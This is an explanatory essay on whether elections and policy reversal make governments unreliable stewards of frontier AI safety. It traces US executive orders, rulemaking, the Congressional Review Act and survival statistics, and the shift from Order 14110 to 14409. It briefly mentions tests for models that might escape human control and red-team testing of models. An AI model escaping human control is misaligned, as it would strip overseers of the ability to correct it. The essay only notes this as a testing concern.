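# Elections, policy reversal and the reliability of governments as stewards of AI safety

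## Why might elections make governments unreliable guardians of AI safety?

AI safety policy consists of the laws, orders and public institutions meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Since 2023, much of the attention has gone to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Governments test these models for dangerous abilities, restrict exports of the chips used to train them, and debate what to require of their developers. Entrusting this work to governments means asking them for stewardship, or lasting responsibility for keeping AI development safe over many years and successive governments.

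One objection is that voters replace governments every few years, and the next government can undo the last one's safeguards. Recent history gives this some support. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, points to a series of international summits that began in Britain in November 2023 as the "AI Safety Summit". By early 2025 it had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Between the two meetings, Americans had elected Donald Trump, who revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in his first days back in office.

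### The argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Keeping frontier AI safe takes steady effort over many years.
2. Elected governments change every few years.
3. A new government can undo what it inherits.
4. Some of the harm that a gap in protection lets through cannot be repaired.
5. Therefore elected governments are weak stewards of AI safety.

Premise 2 is true, but it matters less than it seems to, because a new government often keeps most of the policies it inherits. Premise 3 is true as a matter of law, but the power to undo safeguards doesn't by itself make governments unreliable. A new government can also abolish air traffic control, and that doesn't show that it is likely to. The argument needs governments to undo safeguards often, which is an empirical claim. Suppose each change of government had a one-in-four chance of ending a given safeguard, independently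 of the others. The safeguard would then have about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of surviving four changes. If the chance of ending it were one in twenty, it would have about an 81% chance of surviving. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends heavily on the real rate.

Premise 1 is a forecast about a technology. Even if the dangerous period lasts only three or four years, making steadiness over decades less relevant, it could fall entirely within one careless government's term. Premise 4 is part forecast and part value judgment. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies, so a rule restored two years later comes too late for that model. How much an irreparable harm of unknown probability should count is a question of values that the record of past policy cannot settle.

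The conclusion that governments are "weak" guardians is also a judgment. It depends on whom they are compared with, and it assumes that the lost safeguard was worth having. A voter who thought the rule was a mistake will see its repeal as elections working as they should.

### Orders, memos and rules

How easily a new government can undo a safeguard depends on the safeguard's legal form. The Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, made this point about Obama-era policies when Donald Trump first took office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*. Suppose a US president requires developers to test whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon before they release it, and to send the results to the Commerce Department. The winner of the next election wants to remove this requirement.

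If the testing duty comes from an executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, the election's winner can end it on inauguration day. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that a president may revoke an order immediately and without consulting the other branches, unless Congress has written it into law. An order also needs authority from the Constitution or Congress, so the testing duty would have to rest on an existing statute. Richards gives the example of an order George H. W. Bush issued in April 1992, which required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009, each within a month of taking office. New presidents don't always reverse such orders,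 though, and Trump left Obama's in place for his whole first term.

A memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, is about as easy to reverse. Such memos tell agencies how to run their own affairs, so this version of the duty would reach developers only indirectly, by barring agencies from buying models that their developers had not tested. The election winner's budget director can issue a replacement as soon as it is drafted, because general policy statements and rules of agency procedure are exempt from the public process that protects binding regulations.

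That process is notice-and-comment rulemaking. To make a rule with the force of law, an agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, and invites public comment. It then responds to the significant comments and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, stress that repealing a rule generally requires the same steps. To survive a court challenge, the agency must also explain why it changed course, address earlier factual findings that weigh against the repeal, and consider the interests of people who relied on the old rule.

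Making or repealing a rule takes time, even when the president is pushing for it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the median rulemaking at 13 months, but agencies differ widely. The air office of the Environmental Protection Agency typically needs two and a half years for a significant rule. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered a review of the agency's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the legal basis for vehicle emission standards. The law firm Davis Polk records a proposed repeal in August 2025, more than 570,000 public comments, and a final rule in February 2026. The repeal took effect in April, fifteen months after Trump's order, with the litigation only beginning. E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* reports that states, advocacy groups and industry groups had by then gone to court over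 it.

To avoid the wait involved in repealing a rule, new presidents routinely tell agencies to withdraw rules that have not yet appeared in the Federal Register and to postpone those that have appeared but not taken effect. The first Trump administration's memorandum set a 60-day postponement (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Courts have mostly refused to let agencies go further, reasoning that suspending a published rule amounts to amending it. An agency can also skip public comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

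How long the testing duty lasted would depend heavily on when the Commerce Department published its rule. If the rule came out two years before the election, the duty would probably last into the winner's second year. A freeze would immediately halt a rule published ten days before the inauguration, and Congress could then overturn it.

### The Congressional Review Act

Since 1996, the Congressional Review Act has given Congress a fast way to cancel recent rules. Agencies must send each new rule to both chambers, which can void it by passing a joint resolution that the president signs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021) explains that this is easier than passing an ordinary law because senators cannot filibuster the resolution. A simple majority is enough, whereas ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. Thirty senators can also force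 the resolution out of a committee that has not acted on it. Once the resolution becomes law, the rule is treated as if it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

A president will normally veto a repeal of his own administration's rules, so the Act is mainly useful after a change of party. Its "lookback" provision gives the next Congress a fresh review period for any rule submitted in roughly the last 60 working days of a congressional session. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) estimates that this window opened around August 1 in 2024, which exposed rules from nearly the last six months of the Biden presidency. Of the 20 rules that Congress had cancelled by then, 18 came from an outgoing administration. The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes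 such repeals, found that repealing 15 of them took an average of 48 days each. Congress could therefore repeal a testing rule that the Commerce Department finished in October of an election year by the following spring.

Congress has lately used the Congressional Review Act far more often, and against older agency actions. Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, counts one use before 2017, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. These add up to 42, the same total given in *Congressional Review Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Congress can reach older actions because agencies seldom send it their guidance documents and memoranda, so the review period for these doesn't start. If the GAO later finds that such a document was a "rule", the period starts then. In April 2026 both chambers used this procedure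 against a mining moratorium more than three years old, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) reports. Congress could do the same to AI guidance that was never submitted, though the Act's exemption for rules on agency management may protect some budget-office memos.

The ban on reissuing a rule matters most for stewardship, because it outlasts the Congress that imposed it. A later president who wants to restore the testing duty would need a new statute or a sufficiently different rule, and it is unclear how different the rule must be. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled on the question for the first time, in a case about telecom companies' duty to report data breaches. The majority compared the old and new rules as wholes and let the new one stand, partly because Congress had cancelled a much broader package in which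 breach reporting was only one part. A dissenting judge objected that agencies could now evade the Act with small changes. The ruling may not survive, since the agency has asked for a pause to reconsider its rule. Even on the majority's generous reading, the Act lets Congress cancel a safeguard quickly but provides no quick way to restore it.

### Statutes and treaties

If Congress had put the testing duty in a statute, a newly elected president could not repeal it alone. Repeal would take another law, which needs majorities in both chambers, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. That can take years or never happen. The same requirements make such a statute hard to pass in the first place, so a new Congress facing a hostile president can pass or repeal little. Democrats won both chambers in November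 2026, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) recounts that Trump had already promised to become "Mr. Veto" if they did.

The forms of policy that last are therefore slower to build. Presidents use executive orders because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* notes, they don't have to wait for Congress or for rulemaking. That speed is useful when a technology changes month by month, but it also lets a successor reverse the orders without waiting for either.

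A treaty is in one respect weaker than a statute. Two thirds of the Senate must consent before the United States ratifies one, but the Constitution has no rule on leaving, and presidents have withdrawn on their own authority. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) lists the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, among the agreements that Trump left or moved to leave in his first term. That treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. A treaty on AI testing would bind countries, but it would usually bind companies only through a domestic law that implements it. That law would stay in force after a withdrawal until Congress repealed it.

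### Five kinds of instability

In the cases so far, the election winner wanted to repeal the duty. Safeguards also fail in other ways, and a remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another.

Repeal is the formal removal of a policy by any of the routes above. Non-enforcement leaves the text in place but stops applying it, as when the new Commerce Secretary tells staff to open no cases under the testing statute. Congress can get a similar result by forbidding an agency to spend money on carrying out a rule. Repeal and non-enforcement are both policy reversals because in each case somebody deliberately undid an earlier policy.

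A public body can survive while its mission changes. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later, the United States also renamed its counterpart and gave it the task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

A policy can drift without any decision, losing its effect because nobody updates, funds or enforces it. Suppose the testing duty covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and developers learn to get the same abilities from less. Unless somebody lowers the threshold, the duty will cover fewer of the models with those abilities. Voluntary pledges lose their effect in a similar way. Kraus recalls that leading AI companies promised at the 2024 Munich Security Conference to curb AI's risks to elections. The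 pledge expired at the end of that year, and nobody tried to replace it at the 2025 conference.

The last kind is delay before there is any law to repeal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress as of December 4, 2026, none of them enacted. Most measures in the bill it rates strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect 18 months after enactment. If a president signed it in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, when the next president takes office.

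### Reversals without an election

Elections are only part of the problem, because governments also reverse policy between them. In 2015, Obama revoked one of his own orders on federal energy use to replace it with a broader one. The clearest case in AI policy is France, which proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy about 18 months later, in late 2023, in opposing binding rules for them. Emmanuel Macron was president throughout. Kraus attributes the reversal to the emergence of a promising French AI company, Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister of Macron's, warned that the Act could kill the firm. Kraus considers the change of US administration a major cause of the wider retreat from AI safety, but not a sufficient one, and also cites competition with China and industry lobbying. Whittlestone lists similar possible causes.

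Reversals within a term can also make policy more cautious. In September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described Trump's approach to AI as "all gas, no brakes". Less than three months later, Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and that it was already effectively requiring approval before a model's release. Trump's party had lost Congress in midterm elections between the two reports, so voters may have changed the policy without replacing the president.

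If lobbying, foreign rivalry and alarming events cause many of the reversals in AI policy, then longer terms or fewer elections would not make governments much steadier. This weakens the case against elections, but not the case against relying on governments, because a government that reverses itself mid-term is hardly a better steward than one whose successor does it. Elections do add a risk of reversal that everyone can anticipate. In *Where the candidates stand on AI*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that likely candidates for 2028 have already drawn clear dividing lines on AI, and a company deciding today how much to spend on meeting a federal rule can take that into account.

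## Why can a government not bind its successors, and how often are policies undone?

A government cannot stop its successors from undoing its policies unless it amends the constitution. Even a party sure of governing forever might not keep its promises. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) models a government that has a fixed goal shared by the whole society and knows exactly what its actions will do. That government still does worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by committing to a rule in advance.

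### Time inconsistency

One of their examples concerns a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it won't pay for dams and levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, it will make sense for the government to protect them. So they build, and the army's engineers put up the levees. Such a plan is time-inconsistent because it is the best one to announce but not the best one to carry out later.

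The mathematics is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S the social goal that depends on all four. The public chooses x₁ before the government sets π₂, but with an eye to what π₂ will be. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already history, so the government picks the π₂ at which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could commit itself in the first period would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁, and would want

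(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the influence of the expected levees on where people build. It disappears only if expectations about future policy don't affect what people do today, or if what they do today doesn't affect the goal. The committee's account of the Nobel Prize (2004) in economics, which the two men shared, treats this as the article's key insight. The problem doesn't depend on stupidity, malice or conflict between social groups. On the last point, Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even when all households are identical.

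An AI safeguard could fail in the same way. Suppose a government announces that it will ban the sale of any model that fails a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. Before training begins, the threat of a ban pushes developers toward safer designs. Then one developer spends several billion dollars on a model that narrowly fails. Enforcing the ban would now waste that money and send customers to a foreign rival, so an exemption with a few conditions starts to look reasonable. Developers who foresee the exemption have less reason to design for the test. The parallel is imperfect because the failed model is still dangerous, which gives the government some reason to hold firm. But the pressure to give way exists even if the same party wins every election, which helps explain why governments reverse themselves mid-term.

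Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules that are slow to change. They suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after a two-year delay, except in emergencies. The delay would stop a government from acting immediately on a temptation to change policy. This approach suits the money supply better than frontier AI, where a test can go out of date in less than two years and almost anything can look like an emergency.

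### Credible commitment

If announcements aren't enough, a government needs to make a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the government can't break it or would suffer for doing so. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe two ways a ruler can do this. He can build a reputation by keeping his word, or he can accept constraints that prevent him from breaking it. They think reputation has rarely been enough, and their evidence is the borrowing of English kings.

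In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They were not repaid until 1628. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer fire judges who displeased it. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term debt. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that the government must have become much more trustworthy to be able to borrow so much more at lower rates.

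The constitution alone may not fully explain why lenders trusted the British government after 1688. *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) tracked interest rates and found that the government's credibility rose and fell with which party controlled the Commons, the Lords and the ministry. The government's creditors belonged to the Whig coalition, so their loans were safest when Whigs governed. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage, 2007) dates the consolidation of Britain's credit to 1715, when a long period of Whig supremacy began. In France, a 1715 proposal for limited government was meant to make it easier to repudiate the debt. Requiring several bodies to agree before a policy can change helps on average, but it protects a promise best when the people who would lose from a breach control one of those bodies.

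That is discouraging for AI safety. A king who cheated his lenders had trouble borrowing again. A government that drops an AI safeguard faces no such penalty, and the people it exposes to a future accident are scattered and mostly don't know they are the ones at risk. Reputation also restrains governments least when it matters most. North and Weingast note that rulers broke their word under the strain of major wars, because a regime fighting for survival cares little about its credit in ten years. A government that believes it is in a race for military AI could reason in much the same way.

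### Building for the next government

Besides the problems a government causes itself, an election can replace it with an opponent who may want its policy gone. Alexander Hamilton warned in the *Federalist Papers* that a successor often treats undoing a predecessor's work as the best proof of his own ability. De Figueiredo (2001) quotes this warning in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, alongside the work of Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford. Moe started from the idea that a group that wins power can design an agency however it likes but doesn't own it. Whoever wins next takes over the agency and has every legal right to wreck it. Moe called this political uncertainty.

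A group that fears losing power can build an agency that its rivals cannot control. Wikisum's *Moe*, an archived set of student notes on Moe's 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, lists ways to do this: write detailed requirements into the law, staff the agency with professionals who guard their independence, keep political appointees few, and move decisions toward the courts. These methods make the agency clumsier, and the group would never choose them on technical grounds. The group usually has to compromise with its opponents as well, and they want an agency that works badly. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, labor added awkward provisions to force the agency to act, while business won a fragmented structure that hampered it.

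Insulation can therefore serve an agency's founders at their opponents' expense. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, criticises economists for treating institutions as bargains that leave everyone better off. People can refuse a commercial deal they dislike, but the losers of an election must live under whatever institutions the winners create. Critics of an AI agency insulated in the name of safety would see it as stacked against them and would have good reason to attack it at the first chance.

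Whether a party should insulate a policy from its successors depends on how likely the party is to keep power. Suppose it will hold power next term with probability q. A flexible policy, such as an office that takes its orders from the president, is worth 1 to the party when the party governs and 0 when it doesn't. An insulated policy is worth 0.6 whoever governs, because rigidity reduces its value by 0.4. The flexible policy is worth q on average, so the party should insulate whenever q is below 0.6. It would insulate if it had a 50% chance of winning (0.6 against 0.5) but choose the flexible policy if it had an 80% chance (0.6 against 0.8).

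The calculation assumes that insulation never fails. If an insulated policy has only an even chance of surviving a term in which the other side governs, its value falls to 0.6q + 0.3(1 − q), and the party should insulate only when q is below about 0.43. The calculation also holds the 0.6 fixed, though a rigid AI rule probably loses value every year as the technology changes. It assumes that the party has the votes to insulate a policy, but the parties with the most reason to insulate are the ones that seldom govern. It also assumes that the other side always repeals a policy when it can.

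de Figueiredo drops that last assumption. In his first model, two groups compete for power in election after election, and neither can insulate. The winner puts its own program in place and decides whether to scrap the other group's. A group gets 1 if only its own program is running, 0 if only the other's is, and β if both are. Each group leaves the other's program alone until the other breaks the truce, and from then on scraps it at every opportunity. Let g be the stronger group's chance of winning each election, and δ the weight it gives to the next term relative to the present one. Scrapping the other program pays 1 now and an average of g in each later term, while restraint pays β every term. Restraint is worthwhile for the stronger group if

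β ≥ 1 − δ(1 − g).

With δ at 0.9, evenly matched groups will tolerate each other's programs if β is at least 0.55. If one group wins 80% of elections, β must be at least 0.82, because that group has little to fear from retaliation. Close elections therefore make a truce easier to keep, the opposite of what we would expect from Moe's account.

The truce requires β to be above 0.5, which means the two programs running side by side must be worth more in total than either one alone. AI policy may or may not meet this condition. One party's testing requirement and the other's support for data centers might meet it. If the parties are fighting over a single question, such as whether developers need approval to release a model, the truce holds only if both dislike risk enough to prefer a steady compromise to alternating victories.

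When de Figueiredo allows groups to insulate their policies, the outcome depends on how much insulation reduces a policy's benefit. Both groups insulate if the reduction is small, and neither does if it is very large. In between, only the group that rarely wins insulates, because it prefers a modest permanent benefit to a large one that it will almost never enjoy. He thinks this describes Moe's main examples, environmentalists and consumer advocates, who had long been shut out of power and briefly got the chance to create an agency. Advocates of AI safety may be in a similar position. If so, a clumsy statute would serve them better than a flexible White House office, though they might dislike the statute on technical grounds.

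Dividing power also makes reversal less likely. If undoing a policy required control of three institutions, and each party had an even and independent chance of winning each one, the policy's opponents would hold all three only one time in eight. Real elections aren't independent, since a party that wins the presidency often wins Congress too, so the actual protection is weaker. These ideas are also hard to test. *Strategic Delegation?*, which reports an experiment with US state legislators, notes that political scientists disagree about how to measure both electoral uncertainty and insulation.

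### How often governments undo policies

The best evidence on how long safeguards last in practice comes from studies that follow American policies after their creation.

About three quarters of all executive orders have stayed on the books, although they are easy to revoke and so ought to be the most fragile kind of policy. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied revocations from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an order still in force will end in a given period. She relates that risk to features fixed at signing and to the political conditions facing later presidents. New presidents revoke only a few of their immediate predecessor's orders. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year and amended eight. Obama revoked nine of Bush's and amended four, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's and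 amended two. Clinton signed about 360 orders, Bush about 290 and Obama about 280, so each new president revoked 3% to 7% of his predecessor's.

These figures are a poor guide to disputed orders. Many executive orders deal with matters like federal pay tables or the succession of officials within a department, and they survive because no successor cares about them. Revocations can also be uncontroversial. In 1986 Reagan signed a single order that revoked more than 360 others, most of them long obsolete. It accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data, and her main results weaken when she leaves it out. The order on union notices in the previous section, which changed direction three times in 16 years, is probably a better model for a disputed AI safeguard than the average order.

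On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the order on AI. That is about three times the 25 orders Bush revoked in his whole first year, although Bush's count excludes memoranda. A single day doesn't establish a trend, but a forecast based on the 3% to 7% range would have been far off.

Some orders do become entrenched. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a formal model in which a weak interest group gets an order from a friendly president, grows stronger while the order is in force, and so softens the opposition before the next president takes office. There is still little research on this subject. Writing in Notice & Comment, Thrower reports that Andrew Rudalevige, another scholar of the presidency, could cite her article as one of the only studies of how long executive orders last. She adds that researchers have not yet established whether orders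 that alter earlier orders differ from entirely new ones.

Agencies end more often than their reputation suggests. In a 2002 article on what he called the myth of agency immortality, David Lewis found that 62% of the US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. His companion study, *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, examines whether insulated agencies last longer than others. Its examples of agencies that ended include the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technology, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was merged into the State Department in 1999. Arms control continued after that merger, so an agency's work doesn't always end with the agency.

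Two further studies reach a similar conclusion about programs and laws. Berry, Burden and Howell, in *After Enactment* (2010), followed every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003 and found that restructuring and termination were common. A program was most at risk when the party makeup of the sitting Congress differed sharply from that of the Congress that created it. Maltzman and Shipan, in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), studied how long major laws went before Congress amended them and linked the timing to political conditions at enactment and afterward. Amendment is a weaker event than termination and can strengthen a law, so the number of amendments shows how often Congress returns to a subject but is poor evidence of how often it undoes existing policies.

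The studies support the view that most policies survive most elections, though a change of party puts them at greater risk. The data contradict both the claim that new governments undo everything and the old belief that government programs last forever.

### How survival compounds

Modest risks add up over several governments, as the invented rates in the previous section showed. A rule that survives each four-year term with probability 0.8 has a probability of 0.33 (0.8⁵) of lasting five terms, and half of such rules would be gone in about 12 years. If the probability of surviving each term is 0.95, the probability of lasting five terms rises to 0.77, and half would be gone in about 54 years.

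Lewis's figure of 62% of agencies lost by the end of 1997 implies a rough survival rate of about 0.83 per term, assuming the US government created agencies at an even pace from 1946 to 1997 and each faced the same constant risk. At that rate, 39% would survive five terms. Neither assumption is exactly right, but the result is much closer to the pessimistic case than to the optimistic one.

However, applying a single average survival rate to every rule underestimates how many last. Suppose half of all rules survive each term with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.65. The average in the first term is 0.8, yet about 44% of the rules last five terms, not 33%, because the fragile rules tend to be undone early and those that remain are mostly durable. A safeguard that has already outlived one hostile government is therefore more likely to last than a new one.

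Protection is less likely to last when safeguards depend on one another. If keeping AI safe requires a duty to test, a body able to run the tests and a power to stop a release, then losing any one of them may undo the protection. If each of the three has a 0.95 probability of surviving a term, independently of the others, the probability that all three last five terms is 0.46.

### How far the figures apply to AI

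AI policies will probably survive less often than the studies suggest. The studies' averages include many policies that voters have never heard of, whereas likely presidential candidates are already campaigning on AI. Congress has not enacted a frontier AI safety statute, so federal safeguards have mostly taken the forms that are easiest to revoke. The studies also measure only whether an order or agency still exists. They would count the US institute as a survivor despite its change of name and mission, and a computing threshold as a rule in force even if it no longer catches dangerous models.

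The risk of reversal also depends on which government is in office. *Trump’s Attack* describes how Trump's second administration unwound, in less than a year, a commitment to federal expertise that both parties had supported for more than 150 years. Most of the data come from decades when presidents of both parties left that commitment in place. If the change outlasts Trump, studies that end in 1997, 2003 or 2013 will understate the risk to any safeguard that depends on expert staff.

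Other considerations make the outlook less bleak. If the dangerous period lasts only two terms, a rule with an 80% chance of surviving each term has a 64% chance of surviving both. Some of the revocations in the data were replacements, and a president might well replace a weak AI order with a stricter one after a serious accident. All of these studies are also about the United States, where a new president can change far more alone than a new minister can in a coalition government.

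A survival rate of about 0.8 per term is a reasonable guess for an AI safeguard with its own agency or program. It is probably too low for a statute that both parties voted for, which a hostile government would be more likely to underfund than repeal. When the presidency passes to the other party, the rate is too high for an executive order that the parties openly dispute.

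## How far has White House policy on frontier AI swung since 2023?

Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI was highly vulnerable to reversal because it was an executive order, the parties openly disputed it, and the presidency changed hands while it was in force. Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months after it was signed. Yet in June 2026 he signed his own order inviting developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release.

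### Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. Most of its 36 pages in the Federal Register give tasks to federal agencies. The main demand on frontier developers is in section 4.2. A company training or planning to train a sufficiently large model had to keep the government informed about the training, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm.

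The order set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners also had to report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about a fifth of the main threshold, so the reporting requirement was aimed at future models.

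The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents, among other things, collect information from companies about industries that matter to national defense. Biden could use this power without a fight in Congress, but it didn't let the government stop a release. A developer whose model did badly in its own safety tests had to report the results but could still publish the model.

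In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned the duty into a quarterly reporting requirement, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. A finished rule would probably have outlived the order, at least until Commerce repealed it. But even a quickly finished rule would have come after August 1, 2024, late enough for Congress to cancel it under the Congressional Review Act.

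Agencies made more progress on the tasks the order gave them. On the order's first anniversary, the Biden White House announced that agencies had completed on time every action due by then, more than 100 in all. The administration was assessing its own work, and the count leaves out actions due in the last three months before the revocation. Still, much of the order consisted of one-off tasks such as writing a report or publishing guidance, and a new president can't stop a report that has already been published.

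### What the revocation removed

Trump's party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Order 14110, and he did so with Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Accounts differ on which order he used because two of his early orders deal with 14110, but Trump cited 14148 in a letter to the House of Representatives, printed with the text of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Order 14179, signed three days after 14148 and published in the Federal Register (2025), already describes 14110 as revoked.

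The January 20 order did not single out AI. Order 14110 is the 59th of its 78 items, between an order on COVID vaccination requirements and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The statement of purpose attacks diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" and doesn't mention AI. Eleven of the 78 items are memoranda, so the comparison with George W. Bush's first year is 67 to 25 if only executive orders are counted.

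Revoking an order ends its continuing duties at once but doesn't undo what agencies have already done under it, so Order 14179 directed Trump's advisers to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110. It also called for an action plan within 180 days and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos.

The two memos, M-24-10 and M-24-18, governed how agencies use and buy AI. In April 2025 the budget office replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22. The tone shifted away from caution and toward speed, but many of the safeguards carried over. M-24-10 required extra precautions for AI that could affect people's safety or rights. M-25-21 combines those two categories as "high-impact" AI and still requires testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight.

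Biden's rules for AI in the military and intelligence services, set out in National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, lasted longer than Order 14148 of January 20, 2025 suggested they would. That order told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. Memorandum 25 stayed in place until June 5, 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it. NSPM-11 criticizes the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations and calls for getting the newest models to soldiers quickly. It also requires that the systems be reliable and controllable, orders common testing methods, and recommends consistency with M-25-21.

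| Biden-era measure | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and computing clusters | Ended | Trump revoked the duty on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never finished its rule |
| Budget office memos M-24-10 and M-24-18 | Survived under new names | M-25-21 and M-25-22 replaced them in April 2025 and kept many of the safeguards |
| The US institute | Survived under a new name | The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 |
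| National Security Memorandum 25 | Survived for 16 months, then ended | NSPM-11 replaced it on June 5, 2026 |
| Reports and guidance due in the order's first year | Already completed | The Biden White House counted more than 100 finished actions by October 2024 |

Of the five measures, the one that ended outright was the only one that put a legal duty on frontier developers. The surviving measures were mostly rules for the government itself, so a simple count of these rows understates the effect of the revocation.

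GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the action plan, released in July 2025, treats winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative. Most of the plan concerns speeding up private innovation and building infrastructure, but it also recommended that the US institute work with AI companies to evaluate their frontier models for national security risks. So even when it was most hostile to regulation, six months after the revocation, the administration still supported testing models but had given up on requiring anyone to take part.

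### Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It is mostly about defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks, but Section 3 sets up a two-part process for frontier models.

First, agencies develop classified benchmarks of how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Second, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The section states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

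The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks in Trump's Order 14409 resemble those in Biden's Order 14110. Trump's order goes further in some respects. It offers officials the model itself, whereas Biden's gave the government a company's account of its own tests. Its threshold is also based on what a model can do, which makes it harder to evade than Biden's, which was based on computing power.

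Trump's policy is much weaker in other respects. It is voluntary, whereas Biden's duty was compulsory, so a developer with something to hide can opt out. Its threshold is classified, while Biden's was published in the Federal Register. Its benchmarks cover only hacking, whereas Biden's order also covered help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and models that might escape human control. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security. Early access wasn't new, since the US institute's parent agency already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after release.

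The 30-day limit on the government's access was a compromise. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had allowed 90 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Little else changed. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that *Politico* had published on May 22. The maximum therefore fell by two thirds during a delay of a few weeks, with no election or change of personnel to explain it.

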